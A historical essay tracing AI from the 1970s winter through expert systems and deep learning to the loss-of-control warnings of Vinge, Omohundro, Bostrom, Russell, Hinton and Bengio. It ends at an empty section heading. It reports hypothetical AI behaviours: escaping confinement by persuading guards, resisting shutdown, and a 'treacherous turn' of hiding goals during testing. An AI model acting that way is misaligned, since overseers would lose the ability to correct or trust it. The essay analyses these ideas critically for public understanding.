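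McCarthy also admitted that much research suffered from what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone made a computer do something new and published the fact without explaining what anyone had learned from it. He rated the field "only moderately successful", so he and Lighthill did not differ much about its results. They disagreed about whether scientists could study intelligence in general, and about how long to wait before judging the field, since McCarthy saw no reason to declare failure after 25 years.

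### A British winter

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. Britain had one after 1973. Money for basic AI research dried up quickly, according to Bushell, and Williams (2024) records that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. Edinburgh's troubles also had other causes. Michie's department was already quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and Gregory had left in 1970.

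Haigh finds little sign of the winter that many accounts say Lighthill's report set off in the United States. Membership in the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. American researchers did lose some freedom when Congress told the Defense Department's research agency to fund only work with military uses. Haigh dates this rule to 1973, while Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* dates it to 1969. Haigh traces it to worries about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War, which had nothing to do with Lighthill.

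### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

In the 1980s companies began to buy AI in the form of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum and his students at Stanford built an early one, Mycin, to diagnose blood infections. One rule might be that round bacteria growing in chains are probably streptococci. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program gave a wrong answer, the engineer traced it back through the rules and asked the specialists which one needed changing.

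Expert systems relied on a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject, which was roughly what Lighthill had said would work. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON, which started with 480 rules, to turn customers' orders into working configurations of parts. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, and governments on three continents paid for large programmes.

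Some researchers expected this to end badly. At its 1984 annual meeting, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that he did not think very likely. Military vehicles would fail to drive themselves, every startup would fail and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. Then, he said, "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that might follow an atomic war.

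Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. A property developer had asked him for help with an industrial park devoted to expert systems, believing that such programs already contained everything a person knows. Schank expected large companies to staff AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, then lose patience and complain to the government. He also worried that students would think a doctorate meant building another expert system. Ron Ohlander, from the Defense Department's research agency, thought government money would probably continue for a while.

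These warnings concerned the field's money and reputation. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, asked the researchers to also consider harm to other people. He said that the public feared losing jobs and privacy, and that AI researchers should be as concerned about this as chemists were about toxic waste. Schank told the audience that what the press and the public believed did not matter much.

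By the end of 1987 Ohlander's agency had abandoned its self-driving vehicle. The market for computers designed to run Lisp collapsed the same year, according to Wikipedia's archived article *AI winter*. Customers had found that expert systems, which were meant to replace experts, needed new experts to maintain them. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few companies could afford that many.

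Haigh's columns, including *Between the Booms* in *Communications of the ACM*, collect several measures of the field's standing. The phrase counts come from Google's database of English-language books.

| Measure | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s and 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | Rose steadily | Rose sharply | Fell to less than a third of the peak by 2010 |
| "Expert systems" in books | Not given | As common as "artificial intelligence" at its peak | Fell faster |
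| Attendance at AI conferences | Nearly 1,000 at the main one in 1977 | Peaked in 1986 | Lowest around 1999 |
| Turing Awards for AI | 1971 and 1975 | None | One in 1994, then none until 2011 |

Books lag behind research, and these figures do not measure how much similar work people did under other names. Haigh has also seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that many established professors left the field. The label fell out of favor mainly with companies and funders.

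### The other names

Feigenbaum's supporters had often promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial name than "artificial intelligence". When that name failed too, the same basic idea came back in the 1990s as "business logic". A bank's program for approving loans by rule might have been called AI in 1985 and ordinary software ten years later. When British officials returned to artificial intelligence in 1982, they called it "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems".

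Not all the alternative names for AI began as disguises. Popular Science quotes a University of Washington history according to which AI programmes "had to disguise themselves under different names" to keep their funding, including "informatics" and "machine learning". But Samuel had put "machine learning" in the title of a paper on his checkers program in 1959, when AI was in fashion, and Michie was already using "machine intelligence" in the 1960s. In 1974, the year after Needham advised everyone to forget the label "artificial intelligence", the University of Edinburgh reorganised Michie's old department as a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and Michie got a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. The department later became part of a School of Informatics, but the name had to cover computer science and cognitive science as well as AI.

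Other researchers avoided the term because the AI field had excluded them. By the 1980s its textbooks were almost entirely about symbolic AI. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook took only two sentences to dismiss learning programs that start from a random network, saying that none had met "with any degree of success". People who worked on neural networks therefore published in psychology and engineering, and called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning. In the 1990s some engineers grouped neural networks with methods inspired by evolution under the name "computational intelligence", which a society within the IEEE, the engineers' institute, adopted in the early 2000s.

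Some of the best results of the winter came from these outsiders. Lighthill had thought that programs could learn to recognise speech only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group used statistics instead of rules of grammar. Suppose the sounds in a recording fit "to" and "two" equally well. If "to" follows "want" sixty times as often as "two" does in a large collection of text, the program writes "want to". By 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM did not think of this as AI, although the Defense Department had funded speech recognition under that name in the 1970s.

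Lighthill had also called the recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach". In 1996 the company NCR put a neural network from Bell Laboratories into machines that read the amounts on cheques. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio helped create the system. Lighthill was right that the methods of 1973 would not do these tasks, but the tasks became possible sooner than he expected. He was also partly right about the split. By the early 2010s AI researchers were meeting at about a dozen specialised conferences instead of two general ones.

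### "Artificial general intelligence"

Others disliked what "AI" had come to mean because it promised too little. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play checkers. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory that year, had complained that nobody talked about reproducing the whole range of human intelligence any more, and that he saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems" instead. McCarthy, who had intended "AI" to cover that whole range from the start, was by then writing about "human-level AI".

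Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a person can, though definitions differ. Mark Gubrud, a physics student at the University of Maryland, made the earliest known use of the phrase in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, but few people noticed it. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. He warned that nanotechnology and such machines could start a new arms race. He added "general" to distinguish these machines from existing military software, which was already called AI and was not his concern.

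Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" on their own in about 2002. Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was preparing a book of essays on machines with broad abilities and had considered calling it "Real AI". Legg, who had worked for Goertzel's company, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the book appeared under that title in 2007. They wanted to distinguish their aim from "narrow AI", meaning programs that do one task well. Lighthill had dismissed that aim, and for some years few researchers outside their circle used the term. In 2010 Legg helped to found DeepMind, a London company that set out to build a machine with general intelligence.

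### Images, Go and the return of "AI"

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in an annual competition to identify objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses per photograph, chosen from a thousand possible labels. Theirs missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They had trained it on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, using graphics chips made for video games. They began their paper by describing object recognition as a use of "machine learning methods". Researchers also called such work "deep learning", after the many layers of units in the network.

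AI drew the attention of a wider public in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. The combinatorial explosion is severe in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, against about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means examining some 3.9 billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out promising moves, where the Logic Theorist had used rules of thumb, and another to estimate who was winning.

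McCarthy had written in his reply to Lighthill that a successful Go program would certainly need to divide a position into smaller problems and combine the answers. Nobody programmed AlphaGo to do this. Its networks may have learned something similar from the games they trained on, but it is hard to tell by inspecting the networks. AlphaGo still used one idea from symbolic AI, searching through a tree of moves.

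Companies had started to use "AI" again before the match. IBM applied the term to Watson, the statistical program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, although the company had not used the term for Jelinek's statistical work. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to run its laboratory, Facebook AI Research. Google made the change later. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2015 that machine learning was changing how the company did everything. In April 2016, about six weeks after the match, he wrote to shareholders that the world was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first". He still mentioned machine learning in the letter, and the engineers' methods had not changed since October. In 2018 Google renamed its research division Google AI.

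The companies probably preferred the term because customers and investors recognised it, and because a machine that wins at Go looks more intelligent than one that reads cheques. As the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan pointed out in 2018, the name McCarthy coined had ended up on methods closer to Wiener's. A neural network learns by correcting its errors, which is a kind of feedback.

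## How warnings returned to the field, 1993 to 2017

While companies and funders were avoiding the name "artificial intelligence", the best-known warnings about AI came from people outside AI laboratories. One was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In his list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls a January 1983 article his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He used the word for the point at which something more intelligent than people takes over invention, after which nobody can predict what will happen.

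### Vinge and Joy

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He argued that once something cleverer than people was doing the research, progress would speed up, including progress in making even cleverer minds.

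Vinge took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good and quoted Good's 1965 argument at length, including the condition that the machine be docile. He complained that Good did not pursue the "most disturbing consequences". This is a fair criticism of the 1965 paper, but Good had written about extermination in 1959. Vinge cited neither Turing nor Wiener.

Vinge also argued that nobody could keep such a machine under control. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, thought people could confine it and examine its results before using them. But Vinge asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose guards thought a million times more slowly than they did. For every hour a guard spent on a message, the prisoner would have about 114 years to plan the next one, and eventually some "helpful advice" would lead to the prisoner's release. Vinge thought building rules into the machine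 would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build versions without them. He thought laws against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

The argument about the guards works only if they follow the advice, and the argument about competition concerns people rather than machines. Vinge also accepted that the Singularity might never happen. In that case, he expected hardware to start levelling off in the early 2000s, but it kept improving.

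Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had helped design three microprocessor architectures but had never thought of himself as building an intelligent machine. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Joy grouped robots with engineered organisms and nanotechnology because all three might copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but if a device and all its copies each made one copy an hour, there would be about 16.8 million of them after a day. Joy also feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities.

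Joy's warning was mainly about misuse and accidents, but he also quoted a passage about loss of control. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". The passage troubled Joy, who then found that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He still saw some merit in the reasoning. Joy did not mention that Minsky had made much the same argument in Life magazine thirty years earlier, and he did not name Good or Wiener. He drew on Kurzweil, Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

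Joy wanted people to give up research that was too dangerous. He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. That decision is a counterexample to Vinge's claim that competition makes restraint impossible, at least for weapons of little commercial value. Joy admitted that restraint would be harder where companies expected to make money. By July 2000 his article was "getting a lot of buzz", according to Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership.

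### Why a machine might resist

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded a small institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, then decided that making one safe was the harder problem. In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, he cited Good and Vinge. He thought people misjudged AI because they imagined a human mind in a machine and asked whether it would be friendly or resentful. He wrote that a machine could be dangerous without either feeling, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

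Yudkowsky also argued that a machine could learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing. He told a story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on photographs held back for testing, but failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

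Earlier warnings had not explained why a machine would want to stay switched on, and McCarthy saw no reason it would unless somebody gave it that desire. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro offered a reason in a 2008 paper on the "basic drives" of AI. A chess robot cannot win games while it is off, so if it can reason about its own switch, it has a reason to keep itself from being turned off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win. Samuel had said that machines derive subsidiary aims from the ones their programmers give them, and by Omohundro's argument, self-preservation could be one of these.

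### The 2009 panel

AI researchers took up these ideas officially in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose 1984 meeting had discussed an AI winter. He convened a panel on the field's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the historian Margaret Boden, the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led a winning team in a race for self-driving cars. None of the outsiders who had raised the alarm was on the panel.

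Horvitz asked the panel to consider when machines might reach or surpass human ability, how this would affect society, and what researchers could do in advance. The panel's terms also called for a response to concerns about "loss of human control" and named Good and Vinge as sources of these concerns.

Most of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975, during a moratorium on their research, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. AI researchers felt no such urgency, and many openly called their progress disappointing. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions proposed telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning its attention to shorter-term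 problems.

Some members still wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely, and the panel favoured more work on checking how complex systems behave. A second group worried, correctly, that criminals or hostile governments would use AI in malicious software, though the chairs knew of no cases yet.

The interim report mentioned "the overall comfort of scientists" but did not explain why they were comfortable about control. Slow progress is a reason to think that powerful machines are far off, but it does not show that people will be able to control them when they arrive.

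In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had found the warnings alarmist, partly because they came from outside AI. He said that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". Horvitz also changed his view, though less. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he traced a new long-running study at Stanford University to the panel and made loss of control one of the study's topics. But he told the BBC in January 2015 that he did not think people would lose control.

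### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. A superintelligence, in research usage, is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom quoted Good's definition and argument in his first chapter and mentioned Wiener's 1960 warning in a note. He also drew heavily on Yudkowsky and Omohundro. The book therefore brought together most of the earlier arguments, and it made four claims:

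1. A machine of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so a very clever machine need not have good aims. One that wants only to make paperclips is possible.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay on, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources.
3. If machines improve quickly enough, the first superintelligence may become too powerful for anyone to oppose.
4. Testing may not reveal the danger. A machine that is still weak has a reason to behave well, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off. It can pursue its real goal once they no longer can.

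Bostrom called the change of behaviour in the fourth claim a "treacherous turn". It makes his theory hard to test, because a safe machine and an unsafe one that was waiting to act could both behave well. People would need to learn the machine's goals by some means other than watching its behaviour.

The third claim depends on the step that Good had left out. Bostrom defined the speed of improvement as the effort and skill that go into improving a machine, divided by how hard it is to improve. Suppose a machine does all the work itself, so its skill at the job equals its current ability. Its ability then doubles at regular intervals if each improvement is as hard as the last, but grows by only the same amount each year if improvements get harder in proportion to its ability. Bostrom gave reasons to expect the faster case but had no measurements to confirm it.

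Famous readers helped the book reach a wide public. The entrepreneur Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI was possibly "our biggest existential threat", and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that it could end the human race. The British magazine Prospect later wrote that there was no particular reason to give their views much credence, since neither was an expert in AI, but it took Stuart Russell more seriously.

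### Russell and misstated objectives

Many AI researchers had learned the subject from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook that Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote with Peter Norvig, though he did not found the field or one of its main methods. Near the end of the first edition, published in 1995, he and Norvig asked what would happen if AI succeeded. The 2009 edition discussed the intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky's chapter. Russell had therefore thought about the question for years before he made it the main subject of his work.

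On 1 May 2014 The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article Russell wrote with Hawking and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It was prompted by a Hollywood film. They cited Good and Vinge, and noted that no physical law prevents machines from computing better than brains. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last. They compared the lack of serious research to replying "OK, call us when you get here" to aliens who say they will arrive in a few decades. The article gave little reason to expect machines to do harm, but Russell gave one in November.

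Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that a machine whose objective depends on only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a machine running a farm aims to grow as much wheat as possible, and each extra litre of river water adds a few grains. It will drain the river, because its objective gives no value to the water that remains. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, illustrated the problem with a robot cooking dinner in a house with no meat. The robot cooks the cat because it does not understand that the animal's "sentimental value" exceeds its nutritional value.

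Russell compared this to the stories of the genie and King Midas, much as Wiener had used the monkey's paw, and in his lecture slides he quoted Wiener's 1960 sentence about the purpose put into the machine. He also explained, as Wiener had not, why a machine that searches hard for the best result is more likely to do harm than one that merely takes instructions literally, which might do harm only by chance. The machine that searches will use up anything outside its objective that helps even slightly.

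Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, later blamed this on AI's "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. He thought Turing had such machines in mind when, in 1951, he expected machines to take control. That is a guess, since Turing's lecture does not explain why machines would take control. Russell was also criticising his own field's definition of success, because researchers had long called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions achieved its objectives.

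### A machine that asks first

Russell's remedy was to build machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. The machines would have to learn these from what people do, say and choose. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, applied the idea to Turing's suggestion of turning off the power. In its model, a machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person stop it.

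In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells Russell's example of a program deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The program assigns equal probability to every value the booking could have for her, from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the program asks first, Alice will refuse whenever the value is negative, which happens 40% of the time, and the result is zero. In the other 60% of cases she accepts and gains 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18. Her refusals help the program by preventing bookings that would make her worse off.

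The table adds a case in which the program is more confident and one in which it is certain. Its last column shows what happens if the program mishears one answer in twenty.

| Possible value to Alice | Book at once | Ask, hearing perfectly | Ask, mishearing 5% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.45 |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The safeguard is weakest when the machine is most confident. A program that is certain what Alice wants gains nothing by asking her, and it does better to ignore her if there is any chance of miscommunication. A machine with a fixed objective is in this position. The program in the second row is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. It gains slightly by asking if communication is perfect, but a small rate of error is enough to make it book without asking her.

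Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine never loses by asking people who always choose what is best for them, but real people do not always choose well. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. This is sensible for toddlers, but a machine that knew far more than adults do might come to treat them the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out another problem: a very uncertain machine would defer so often that it would be of little use.

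Neth adds that a machine may not value learning. The off-switch result resembles a theorem published in 1967 by Good, who had earlier described the intelligence explosion. The theorem states that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but it assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that real machines will meet these conditions, and notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such an agent. Russell himself listed further problems, including whose preferences to follow when people disagree, and how to stop a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

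### Replies from the field

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the 2009 panel and was now chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in March 2015. He said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People had not yet landed there, he said, so nobody could usefully work on the problem. Russell later answered that companies were spending heavily to reach human-level AI, which was more like moving everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. The two men were fairly close technically, and in 2000 they had written a paper together on inferring an agent's objectives from its behaviour, an approach that became part of Russell's remedy.

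Russell also objected to confident claims that powerful AI would never arrive. In his slides, he noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example shows that an expert can be wrong to say "never", but it is not evidence that AI was close. Simon's forecasts for AI had been too optimistic.

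Others thought the warnings drew attention to the wrong thing. In *The Myth Of AI*, a 2014 conversation, Lanier compared belief in AI to a religion whose followers build pyramids for a god while an elite benefits. MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky's institute, described the conversation as partly a response to Bostrom. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied in the same discussion that people were projecting a male desire for dominance onto machines. His objection works against stories of resentful robots, but not against Omohundro's argument, in which a chess robot protects its switch only in order to win.

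### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought the outsiders and the researchers together at a private meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom attended, as did Russell, Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and Selman and Boden from the 2009 panel. The institute then published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Norvig, Hawking, Musk, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed it, and thousands of others signed later. Musk gave $10 million for research.

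The letter was mild enough for people who disagreed about the danger to sign. It did not mention extinction or include a request to slow down. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) described the research it recommended in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The topics included law, employment, proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification is what people want, and keeping the ability to correct the system afterwards. A signature is therefore evidence that someone considered this research worthwhile, but not that they expected a catastrophe.

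The institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, where Horvitz's panel had met eight years earlier. The meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed them, including Russell, Bengio, LeCun and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Hawking and Musk also signed.

Several principles covered subjects that the 2009 panel had wanted to play down. One called for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. A third advised against strong assumptions about the limits of future AI, because researchers had no consensus. The principles were voluntary, and none specified who would decide whether a laboratory had followed them.

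## Why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico meeting of 2015, but for the next eight years neither made loss of control his main concern. They thought machines as intelligent as people were many decades away. In the first half of 2023 both men decided that such machines might be only years away, and they began to warn the public. Most people who had raised the alarm since 1993 had never built an important AI system, whereas Hinton and Bengio had helped develop the methods behind the newest ones.

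### Two careers in neural networks

Hinton became interested in the brain in about 1965, when a school friend told him that memories might be spread over many neurons, as a picture is spread over a hologram. He earned his doctorate at Edinburgh under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, the former chemist who sided with Lighthill. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded in Stockholm during Nobel week, he recalls that AI journals would hardly publish work on neural networks. He persisted because the brain is a network of neurons that can learn complicated things.

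In 1983 Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns without anyone giving it the right answers. As Joshua Rothman explained in a 2023 New Yorker profile of Hinton, the network has a "waking" phase, in which it adjusts its connections to fit real examples, such as faces. In its "sleeping" phase, it generates faces of its own and adjusts its connections to fit those less well. Hinton hoped that brains learned this way.

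Another algorithm, backpropagation, worked better on computers. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how it could train a network with several layers. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, starting at the output and working backwards. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by 2 at one connection and by 3 at the next. An input of 1 gives 6, but the right answer is 5. A small change to the first connection changes the output by three times as much, and one to the second by twice as much. The algorithm therefore lowers the first more than the second, say by 0.06 and 0.04. The output falls to about 5.74, and the computer repeats the process until the error is small.

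Hinton and his colleagues did not think that brains learned by backpropagation, and he told Rothman that he found it "so unsatisfying intellectually". He still used it, including in the network that won the 2012 image competition. Google then bought the company he had formed with his two students, and he worked at Google for a decade.

Bengio began his research in 1986. For his master's thesis he trained a Boltzmann machine to recognise spoken syllables. He remembers that Hinton, as an external reviewer, wrote something like "This should not work", but it did. As a professor at the Université de Montréal, Bengio later worked on attention, a method that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. For example, when translating "bank" in "the bank of the river", a network can give extra weight to "river". Attention led to the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT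 and other large language models. Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award.

### What they thought before 2023

Hinton was gloomy about AI long before he left Google. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, he told Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and was in the camp that is "hopeless", because political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) compared this to J. Robert Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with something "technically sweet" and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

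The magazine's reporter then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. He replied that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He mentioned one exception, a baby and its mother, where biology helps the baby. He gave almost the same answer in Stockholm nine years later. Hinton therefore changed his mind mainly about when AI would become more intelligent than people, not about whether it would be difficult to control. In 2015 he had predicted a date when he would be over 120 years old.

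Bengio had thought about AI's effects on society for some years. He helped start the work that led to the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, and he worried about jobs, automated weapons and biased data. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood Russell's arguments about loss of control but continued his work as before.

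Bengio's reasons for not working on AI safety were much like Andrew Ng's. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably use methods unlike the current ones, so researchers could hardly design safeguards for it yet. He also expected great social benefits to come first. He was glad others studied AI safety, but he kept working on adding deliberate reasoning to neural networks.

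### Hinton's spring of 2023

In his last years at Google, Hinton was trying to make computers more like brains. An ordinary computer stores the strength of each connection in a network as a number. Hinton wanted chips that stored it physically, in how well part of the chip conducts electricity. He hoped this would cut the power a large network uses from a megawatt to about thirty watts. But nobody could copy what such a chip had learned to another chip. Its knowledge would die with it, so he called the approach "mortal computing".

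In the spring of 2023, Hinton had what he called an "epiphany". He described it that October on a panel at CBMM (2023), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For fifty years he had believed that making AI more like the brain would make it work better. He now thought that digital networks were probably "just a better form of intelligence", which could not have evolved because it uses too much energy.

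Hinton went public over the next few months. In March, when CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. At the start of May the public learned that he had left Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned to share his concerns, and that he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. "I'm sounding the alarm," he told an MIT conference that week, MIT Sloan reported. At a talk in Cambridge he admitted that he still could not take the danger seriously "emotionally", according to the New Statesman.

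Hinton told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. A few months later he told Rothman that he did not regret the work. Others thought he should have spoken sooner about different harms. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had forced out of its AI ethics team, as saying he was skipping over discrimination and hate speech to worry about "something farther off".

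### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton thought digital intelligence was superior mainly because identical networks can share what they learn. A company can train many copies of a network at once, each on different material. Suppose training would raise the strength of a certain connection by 0.03 in one copy and lower it by 0.01 in another. The computers average the two changes and raise the strength by 0.01 in both copies, so each learns from both sets of material. With ten thousand copies, a network can learn ten thousand different things at the same time. People can't do this because their brains are wired differently, so a connection strength that is useful in one brain would be useless in another.

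People have to use language instead, which is slow. Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, gives the rate of speech as 39 bits per second. In an exchange quoted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton told the CBS interviewer Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections. Stored at 16 bits each, a common choice, these would take up 16 trillion bits.

| How the 16 trillion bits travel | Bits per second | Time |
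|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | About 13,000 years |
| A fast office connection | 1 billion | About four and a half hours |
| A fast link in a data centre | 100 billion | Under three minutes |

These figures are rough, and they overstate the difference in useful knowledge. Many of the bits may matter little, and a listener who already knows a lot can learn something important from one short sentence. But even if only one bit in a thousand mattered, conveying those bits by speech would take thirteen years.

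Hinton had also worked on "distillation", a method closer to teaching. A small network learns from the answers of a large one, including the probabilities the large network gives to other plausible answers. He compared this to an art teacher who says that a painting is by Titian but looks rather like a Raphael. Unlike averaging, which works only between copies of the same network, distillation works between networks of different designs.

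This part of Hinton's argument described existing practice, since companies in 2023 were already training large networks by pooling what separate copies learned. The copies serving the public did not change their connections as they talked, so they were not all learning from every conversation. Sharing knowledge quickly also does not make a machine good at using it.

### Backpropagation and the brain

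Hinton's second reason was that backpropagation might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain does. He pointed out that a brain has about 100 trillion connections, a hundred times as many as the largest chatbots of 2023, yet a chatbot knew far more than any person. He inferred that it had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

The chatbot had also been trained on far more text than any person could take in. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would need over 27,000 years to get through that many. A brain has more connections than a network but has to learn from far less experience. The brain's method could be better for learning from little experience, and the chatbot could still store more facts.

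In reply to the claim that brains learn from less data, Hinton told the MIT panel that people had been comparing a university student with a network that starts out knowing nothing. If the student and a large language model both face a new task and see only a few examples, the difference is much smaller. Suppose both see three sentences in an invented code and have to decode a fourth. The student relies on years of earlier learning, so it is fair to let the model use its own. This comparison shows that a trained network can learn quickly, but it does not settle which learning method is better, because the model needed so much more text to reach that point.

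TIME estimated in 2023 that AI systems might have 100 trillion connections in less than five years. Hinton thought much smaller networks might already learn better than people, so his argument did not depend on this estimate.

### Control as a subgoal

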